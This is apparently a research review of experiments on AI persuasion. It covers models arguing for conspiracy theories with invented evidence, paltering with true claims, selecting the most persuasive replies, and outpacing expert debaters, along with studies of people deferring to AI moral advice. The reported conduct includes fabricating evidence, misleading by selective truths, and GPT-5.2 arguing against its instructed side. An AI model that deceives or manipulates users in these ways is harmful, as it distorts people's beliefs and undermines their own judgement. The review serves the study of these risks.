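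These results are fairly good news for AI-assisted reflection. People with firm beliefs changed their minds when a model gave them relevant and mostly true evidence, and a model that gave them none had no effect. However, the theories in these experiments were nearly all false, so true evidence supported what the model was instructed to argue.

### Talking undecided people into a conspiracy theory

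In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how AI persuades people both for and against conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides what they believe. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. In three of the studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

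One participant gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with the claim and supplied made-up evidence for it. By the end, the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and rated the claim 99. A second conversation corrected the false evidence, and the rating fell to 10.

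The table gives the average changes in points. The last column shows how many of the model's checkable claims for the theory were false, according to another AI model with web access.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
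| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage, even though 91% of the participants' theories in the first three studies were rated false when checked. For GPT-4o, the difference between the two directions could have been due to chance. Claude and Grok raised belief slightly more than they lowered it, while Gemini did the opposite. The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive either. When arguing for a theory, Claude made the fewest false claims of the three newer models and raised belief the most. Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least, though it also ignored its instructions more often.

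These studies had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. The figures compare ratings before and after the conversation, so they may include a little drift. For example, if ratings in the first study would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the model actually raised belief by 14.6 points and lowered it by 11.1. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups would be the same either way. That gap is half the width of the range in which participants' starting ratings had to fall, and the median conversation took only about five minutes.

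Participants also showed little sign of noticing which model was misleading them. In the first study, they rated the misleading model, which argued for the theory, as more informative, more collaborative and better at arguing than the model that argued against it, and about as unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. The misleading model may have seemed more agreeable because participants had picked theories they found partly credible. People who trusted AI at the start were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

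Very large changes of mind did occur more often with debunking. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in changing people's minds more completely. The rating scale could explain part of the difference. Participants started at about 55 out of 100 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points at all.

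Corrections worked well. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second model rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were ideal. The researchers revealed the deception and corrected it immediately, and the second model had read the whole conversation, including the first model's instructions. Someone misled by an assistant in ordinary life may never learn that they need a correction.

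What people would say in public changed differently from what they believed. In the fourth study, which used the newer models, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the model argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points. People may be more careful about claims they make under their own name. That could partly protect moral deliberation in groups, where participants have to state and defend their views, but private beliefs still affect how people vote.

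### The effect of telling a model to be accurate

In the third study, Costello and colleagues used standard GPT-4o again, and the only change was an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, about two thirds less than before, and the share of false claims in those arguments fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

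The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. The evidence for most of these theories is poor, so a model limited to accurate evidence has less material to use.

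GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, behaved similarly without being told to. When instructed to promote a theory and allowed to lie, it complied in only 21% of conversations, refused in 16% and argued against the theory in 62%. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three newer models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so a model can behave this way by default, but most of the newer ones did not.

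Even so, accurate claims can mislead. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose when the model argued for a theory, by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and by 5 in the third. They call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully say that NASA erased its original Apollo 11 tapes, but leave out that recordings of the broadcast survive. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related. An assistant that picks ten true arguments out of 200 to favour one side would be doing the same thing.

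### Moral questions without an answer key

Researchers can call debunking a conspiracy theory an improvement because they can independently establish whether the theory is true. To check whether NASA landed people on the Moon, for example, they can consult documents, rocks and witnesses. There is no comparable way to check answers to most disputed moral questions, even if moral facts exist.

Suppose researchers repeated the 2026 experiment with the claim that eating meat is wrong. One model argues for it and raises agreement by 12 points, while another argues against it and lowers agreement by 12. The ratings would show that both models were persuasive, but not which one, if either, had misled people. Someone who already had a view about meat would probably say the group that moved away from that view had been misled.

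A fact-check would settle part of the question, because moral arguments usually include factual claims. Consider this one:

1. Pigs can suffer.
2. Most pigs on factory farms suffer severely.
3. It is wrong to cause severe suffering for the sake of taste.
4. So it is wrong to buy pork from factory farms for its taste.

A fact-checker could examine the first two steps, and if either were false the argument would fail. The third step is a moral claim, which no document or measurement can settle. In the 2026 experiment, the software that selected claims for checking kept only those that someone could verify, so it left out what it classified as "normative-political evaluations". This loses little in a conversation about the Moon landings, but in a moral conversation it would leave out the most important premises.

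An instruction to be accurate has the same limitation. It protected people from conspiracy theories because the accurate evidence was mostly on one side. Where both sides of a moral question have serious arguments, a truthful model can argue well for either. It could describe the suffering of farmed animals, or the livelihoods and traditions that depend on farming, without saying anything false. It would probably keep most of its persuasive effect in both directions. The instruction would still be worth having because it would stop the model from inventing evidence, but it would not show whether people had moved towards a better view.

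GPT-5.2's behaviour is also harder to judge on questions whose answers can't be checked. Most people would be glad that it argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them. If a model was told to promote one side of the debate about eating meat and argued against it instead, its training would have determined which side people heard. The model might be right, but its users could not confirm this as they could with the Moon landings.

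Corrections would have a similar problem. In the experiment, the second model had specific false claims to rebut. After an honest moral conversation there would be none, so a second model could only present the arguments for the other side. The person might well move back, perhaps past where they started, as participants did in the experiment. When the original theory is false, overshooting does no harm. On a moral question, it might just mean that the second conversation was more persuasive.

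The antisemitism study comes closest to measuring a moral change. Rabb and colleagues measured participants' favourability towards Jews as well as their belief in the theories. Debunking did not significantly change favourability overall. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group, even though the model had instructions only to debunk a factual belief. This suggests that some moral attitudes rest partly on false beliefs and can improve when those beliefs are corrected. AI could do a lot of good in this way, but it would help less with disagreements that remain once people agree on the facts, such as whether to accept totalism or a critical-level view.

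Even in this case, the only measured result is that favourability went up. Calling that an improvement depends on the judgement that prejudice against Jews is wrong, which hardly any reader will dispute. Researchers could make more use of such near-universal judgements, for instance by testing whether an assistant that has to be truthful can weaken people's opposition to slavery. If it could, nobody should trust it with harder questions. If it couldn't, that would be somewhat reassuring, but widespread agreement is a weaker basis than evidence for deciding which answer is correct. In Aristotle's Athens, where slavery was widely accepted, researchers running the same test might have counted opposition to it as the mistake.

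## Speed and volume as the source of AI's persuasive advantage

If a person has time to read only ten arguments, an assistant with 200 to choose from can slant the selection. Volume could also persuade people more directly, if hearing more arguments for a claim makes them believe it more. Researchers tested this in two large British studies of political persuasion, one comparing AI models with each other and one comparing them with skilled humans.

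### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking with a model instructed to argue for it. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them 6.9 points.

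The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, what it knew about the person, and its post-training, the extra training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. The table shows how much some of these changes added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 (same size, newer post-training) | 3.5 |
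| Sending the reply that a second model expects to persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising because many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and political party. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect without this information at 8.5 points, and personalization increased it by about 5%. The comparison probably understates how much tailoring matters, though, since any model can learn about a person from the conversation.

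Telling the model to provide facts worked best of eight strategies. "Moral reframing", which ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who expected AI to win people over by playing on their values or seeming to listen.

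The second row of the table describes a small working version of the search for persuasive arguments that worries Wei Dai. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points on average to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their replies at each turn were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

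The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim went with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental changes, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so part of the effect could come from something else that the instructions changed.

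### Why more claims meant less accuracy

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using an AI model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups usually did worse. The instruction to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, which was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than its older version. Picking the most persuasive of 12 replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. That drop is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if this selection favors surface appeal as well as soundness.

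Falsehoods might be more persuasive than facts, or a model that has to produce 25 claims might run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, too, the models that made the most false claims were not the most persuasive.

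If inaccuracy is only a by-product, developers may be able to reduce it without making their models less persuasive. One method in the study, training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations, raised the models' accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

Without such care, though, a model built to persuade could mislead people a great deal. The researchers used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The model made 22.1 claims per conversation versus 5.6, and 29.7% of them were false versus 16.0%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

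### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI might out-persuade even elite humans because it can produce information almost instantly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), using four experiments that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to either a person or a model, without being told which, and most of them discussed one of ten British policy proposals. The researchers instructed the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best before.

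| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders tested in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average. AI's lead was also larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, the people a persuader most needs to reach.

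In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The model was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. The stakes were tiny, but deciding how much to donate is closer to a moral choice than rating a housing policy is.

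All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, and they could only type. Canvassers normally work face to face, so they may not have been able to use all their skills. The results also may not apply to persuaders people already know and trust, such as friends, doctors or, in a moral conversation, a priest or an old teacher.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

In the first experiment, human debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried to close this gap in two ways, by improving the humans and by limiting the AI.

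To make the human debaters more persuasive, the researchers brought back 43 of them for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

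To hold back the AI, the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, with some random variation, and aimed for messages of 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the average length of the AI's messages so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected, then the next target is

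(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, suppose 40% of the conversations are complete and the AI has averaged 60 words instead of 51. The target for the remaining conversations is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice the AI's messages averaged 55 words, close enough to the coached debaters' 59.

Multiplying the length of a message by the average number of messages gives the amount of text that each person had to read:

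| | Full-speed AI | Slowed AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before a reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Messages per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words the person reads | about 1,900 | about 350 | about 280 |
| Checkable claims | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Effect compared with full-speed AI (points) | | −4.2 | −4.1 |

(The debaters' number of claims is worked out from the increase after coaching, which was about 1.6 claims or 54%.)

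The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so one side may have had a small advantage, but a lead of 4 points is very unlikely. This is the best evidence so far that AI's advantage over skilled humans depends on how much it can write in the time available. Still, the slowed AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect with less than a fifth of the words.

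We can't tell from the experiment whether length or delay mattered more, because the researchers changed both at once. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about eight minutes to read everything the full-speed AI wrote. With the slowed AI, they would read for a minute and a half and wait for nearly ten minutes, which would give them time to think of objections. Testing long messages that arrive after a delay and short ones that arrive at once would help separate the two explanations. If delay alone made the AI less persuasive, time to think would be an important part of the explanation, and developers could slow down an assistant without making it say less.

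Participants also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher for human-likeness than the full-speed version, which may have changed how they treated it. But the largest changes in their ratings were about information. They rated the strength of the slowed AI's arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

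### Why more claims might persuade people

Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Claim count predicted persuasion better than word count did. After adjustment for claim count, AI and human persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better or connected them more skilfully. The 89% figure describes differences between group averages, so counting claims wouldn't necessarily predict how much any one person changes their mind.

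Additional claims also seem to bring smaller and smaller gains. The full-speed AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed version and was 4.2 points more persuasive, which is 0.17 points per claim even if the claims explain the entire difference. The 2025 experiments, where conversations usually contained fewer claims, gave an estimate of 0.3 points per claim. The two studies may have counted claims differently, but diminishing returns would be unsurprising. An assistant that produced a thousand arguments would probably not be vastly more persuasive than one that produced forty, at least within one conversation.

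Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade people, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. More claims might also make it more likely that one of them suits the person hearing them. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing someone's mind. The chance of changing their mind would be 23% with five claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37. An assistant could then be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person, which might help to explain why personal information added so little.

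People might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. Or long, fast messages might leave them too little chance to think of counterarguments. But opinions formed with less thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders' over the following months, which counts somewhat against this last explanation.

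These explanations matter for authorship. If each claim adds weight because the person has considered it, a well-informed assistant is mostly helping them reason. If the number of claims is what impresses people, the assistant is persuading them through a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues would class as manipulation where it is likely to damage the person's decision-making. Both could happen in the same conversation. An experimenter could test for the shortcut by adding true but irrelevant claims and seeing whether people still become more convinced.

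In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that evidence and argument are the crucial ingredient in AI persuasion, and that this is good news for human rationality. It is certainly better than finding that flattery or emotional stories work best. But people also need to tell good evidence from bad, and in the 2026 study they mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

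The pace of the conversations may partly explain the AI's persuasive advantage. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so someone who heard 37 claims in that time had about 23 seconds for each, including time spent writing replies. People could look up the claims afterwards if they kept a record, and in a reflection lasting centuries others would surely check them. A reflection lasting months would leave much less time for checking, unless people trusted other AI systems to do it.

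It is less clear how this applies to moral questions. The participants discussed policies, whose merits usually depend on facts about costs and effects, and the researchers counted only checkable claims. A debate about whether to create extra happy people contains few such claims. AI might have a smaller advantage there, or a rapid supply of thought experiments and objections might have the same effect as a rapid supply of facts. Thought experiments are easier to examine than statistics because a person can consider them without looking anything up. But examining one properly takes time, and a fast assistant could easily move on to the next too soon.

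### Arguing back less against AI

People may also resist persuasion less just because they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments conducted with S. Jung and published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human participant. In both cases, a model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of each participant's view.

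Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used words like "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as hard-coded or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in arguing with it. But arguing also leads people to come up with reasons for their own position, which makes them harder to persuade.

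Three variations support this explanation. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded and when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. The last result is harder to reconcile with work by Tormala and Lu, summarized in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* They found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI wrote them, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. People may well hold both beliefs about AI, and the situation may determine which matters more.

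The conspiracy experiments by Boissin and colleagues found no such advantage, since people changed their minds about equally whether they thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. One possible reason is that people don't expect to persuade either one. Believers in a conspiracy theory may also care enough about it to argue with anyone, whereas few people care that much about when to exercise. If so, people would resist AI more on moral questions they care about than on the unfamiliar ones, such as population ethics, that a long reflection would have to settle.

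This tendency probably explains little of AI's lead over the debaters, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI. But some may have guessed when 294 words appeared in under a second. The slowed AI seemed more human, so people may have argued with it more, which could partly explain why it was less persuasive.

People using an AI for moral deliberation would normally know that it was an AI, and would often want help rather than a debate, so they might argue even less than Tomaino's participants did. Those participants were right that they couldn't change the model's position, since it had instructions to oppose them. But by not arguing, they also missed the chance to find out how well they could defend their own positions.

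## How people take moral advice from AI

Someone who asks a model whether they treated a friend badly may just want an answer, whereas in the experiments on conspiracy theories and policies, models argued at length with people who hadn't asked for advice. Moral advice is often only a few sentences long, and the person asking may already know all the relevant facts. They may examine the adviser's reasons and find them convincing, or they may show what philosophers call *moral deference*, adopting the judgement because the adviser gave it, without seeing for themselves why it is right.

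### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

In earlier experiments, people followed moral advice from AI even when there were warning signs, but that advice came without arguments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested advice that included them. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers gave arguments for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans, who each read one answer before judging a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley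 by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

People who read advice in favour of the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read advice against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which view the majority took. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed "moral advisor" made little difference.

Most people didn't seem to notice that the advice had influenced them. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. That figure alone is weak evidence, because if the advice had changed only one answer in five, the 80% would be right. But the replies also show what judgement people believed they would have made without advice. If people could set the advice aside, these hypothetical judgements would be about the same whichever advice they had received. Instead, they still depended on the advice, in most comparisons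 about as much as the real judgements did.

The effect may be smaller among people in general, because Krügel and colleagues, as planned, analysed only the 767 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice probably paid more attention to it. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2022, but newer models aren't fully consistent either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts mostly stayed the same after superficial changes but shifted with the point of view.

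Later experiments repeated the main result with other questions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found, in two studies with 1,925 participants, that ChatGPT's advice was about as influential as an expert's, though some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those based on negative emotions. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in any of four studies. In the last of these, 356 people decided four dilemmas, read two sentences of advice for or against each choice, and said whether they would choose the same way again. Opposing advice made them less likely to stand by their choice. It had more effect when it favoured helping others or refusing to kill than when it favoured self-interest or sacrificing one person for many.

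If this holds generally, AI advice could reinforce common moral opinion more easily than correct it. That would be a problem for a long reflection, whose main purpose is to find mistakes that nearly everyone shares.

### Advice with good, bad or no reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on why people follow such advice. The study used everyday dilemmas instead of trolley problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, rated what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

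In the first experiment, 189 people considered six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read self-interested advice gave ratings about 13 points more self-interested than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but followed advice attributed to either about equally.

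The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. Each of the 490 participants rated a dilemma and then tried a model called AdviceAI, which gave some of them useful answers and others useless ones. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, for example, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then read advice on the original dilemma and rated it again. The advice appeared to come from AdviceAI but was actually one of the passages from the first experiment. The table shows the average changes in rating, in points, implied by the researchers' statistical model. Positive numbers mean more altruistic ratings.

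| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After self-interested advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

People considered the useless AdviceAI much less trustworthy, but they followed its advice on the dilemma just as readily (the difference between the two rows could be due to chance). Self-interested advice had the larger effect here, which seems to conflict with Wolff's results. The scale may partly explain this. People in the third experiment started at about 25, and if the same was true here, they had three times as much room to move towards self-interest as towards altruism.

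In that third experiment, 663 people received useful answers from AdviceAI and then one of three kinds of self-interested advice. Some read the original passage with its reasons. Others read a bare recommendation, padded to the same length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

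A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards self-interest. A recommendation with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from self-interest. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal and advise treating it with caution.

The experiment makes it unlikely that good reasons accounted for most of the persuasion, but they may have accounted for some of it. Landes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 9 points, in people's final ratings. Comparing each person's ratings before and after can detect smaller differences, but it could still have missed a real difference of 3 points.

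Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently reached a similar conclusion in *Justification optional* (2026; an earlier version circulated in 2025 as *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). They gave 1,269 people advice on a trolley-style dilemma, either with or without a justification. People accepted the advice as readily without a justification as with one, even when they thought the adviser was human. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

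### Whether people were deferring

Landes and colleagues conclude that their participants were deferring, because the advice kept most of its effect when the reasons were removed. The adviser's record made no difference, so trust in the adviser doesn't explain why people followed the advice. They seem to have checked that it wasn't obviously wrong and then moved towards it. Many people treat code from a model the same way, running it after a quick look without working out whether it is correct.

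This kind of deference is hard to defend, even for someone who thinks deference is often sensible. Believing a physicist about states of matter makes sense because physicists have earned that trust. Torges expected deference to AI to spread because the systems would keep being right, but the people in the second experiment were willing to follow one that had just given absurd answers. They may have thought AdviceAI had improved when it gave a sensible final answer, since their ratings of its quality rose sharply after they read it.

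The experiments don't rule out another explanation, though. Everyone knows why someone might prefer $300 to $200, so people who read the bare recommendation could have supplied the reasons and weighed them themselves, in which case the advice prompted reflection. This could also explain why models failed to weaken belief in conspiracy theories when they offered no counterevidence. Believers needed information they didn't have, whereas the laptop dilemma already contains everything relevant.

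A better test would use a moral question whose main arguments are new to people, such as the choice between totalism and a critical-level view. A long reflection would need people to think for themselves about questions of this kind. If a bare recommendation persuaded people in the test as well as a reasoned one, deference would be the likely explanation. The test should also include a group that rates the question twice without advice, because some people change their minds on a second look. The third experiment had no such group.

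Participants who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink, but they changed their ratings by about as much as the others. Most participants said that the advice hadn't affected their answer, and that a recommendation from AdviceAI wasn't in itself a reason to change it. As in the trolley experiment, people seem to be poor judges of what influenced them.

### Changing people's broader moral leanings

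Advice on one dilemma may not change a person's general moral outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer exposure does in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which bases morality on rules such as never intentionally sacrificing a pedestrian, and the other from utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest overall well-being. After a first round without AI, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the versions and judged each dilemma themselves.

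People may reject a harmful act because it breaks a rule or because they expect it to turn out badly. The researchers therefore used process dissociation to measure the two leanings separately. Let *c* be the share of cases in which someone rejects harm that would not lead to the better outcome, and *i* the share in which they reject harm that would. Their utilitarian score is *U* = *c* − *i*, and their deontological score is *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*). For example, someone who rejects 90% of the first kind of harm and 60% of the second has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.86. If they later reject only 40% of the second kind, *U* rises to 0.5 while *D* falls only to 0.8.

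Each model raised the score that matched its principles and left the other about the same. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalized the arguments. However, the later test reused the same dilemmas, so people may have partly remembered their earlier verdicts. In a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people evaluated social policies, which is harder to explain by memory.

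In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of a 9-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Arguments for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0. Arguments for strictness raised it from 3.2 to 4.4 among the 26 people in that comparison. Ratings barely changed when another chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality.

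A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate the same thing again, even when nobody argues with them. The comparison conversations don't fully control for this, since they covered scenarios whose ratings averaged about 5.5 to begin with. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the evidence would be more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people away from the middle.

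Participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people were unaware of its influence. Asking participants directly what they thought the chatbot was designed to do would have been a better test.

### Handing over value judgements in ordinary use

Experimenters decide when their participants receive advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at what people ask for themselves. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, without reading private conversations themselves. It looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone: by distorting their beliefs about reality, by replacing their value judgements, or by taking over actions that should express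 their values. For value judgements, the classifier used four levels:

| Level | How the person uses the AI |
|---|---|
| None | To clarify their own values and hear several perspectives |
| Mild | Occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for value judgements, such as "tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

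Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be at least 10,000 severe cases daily. The team analysed 7,883 conversations at the moderate or severe level, about one in 190 if these were all the cases in the sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

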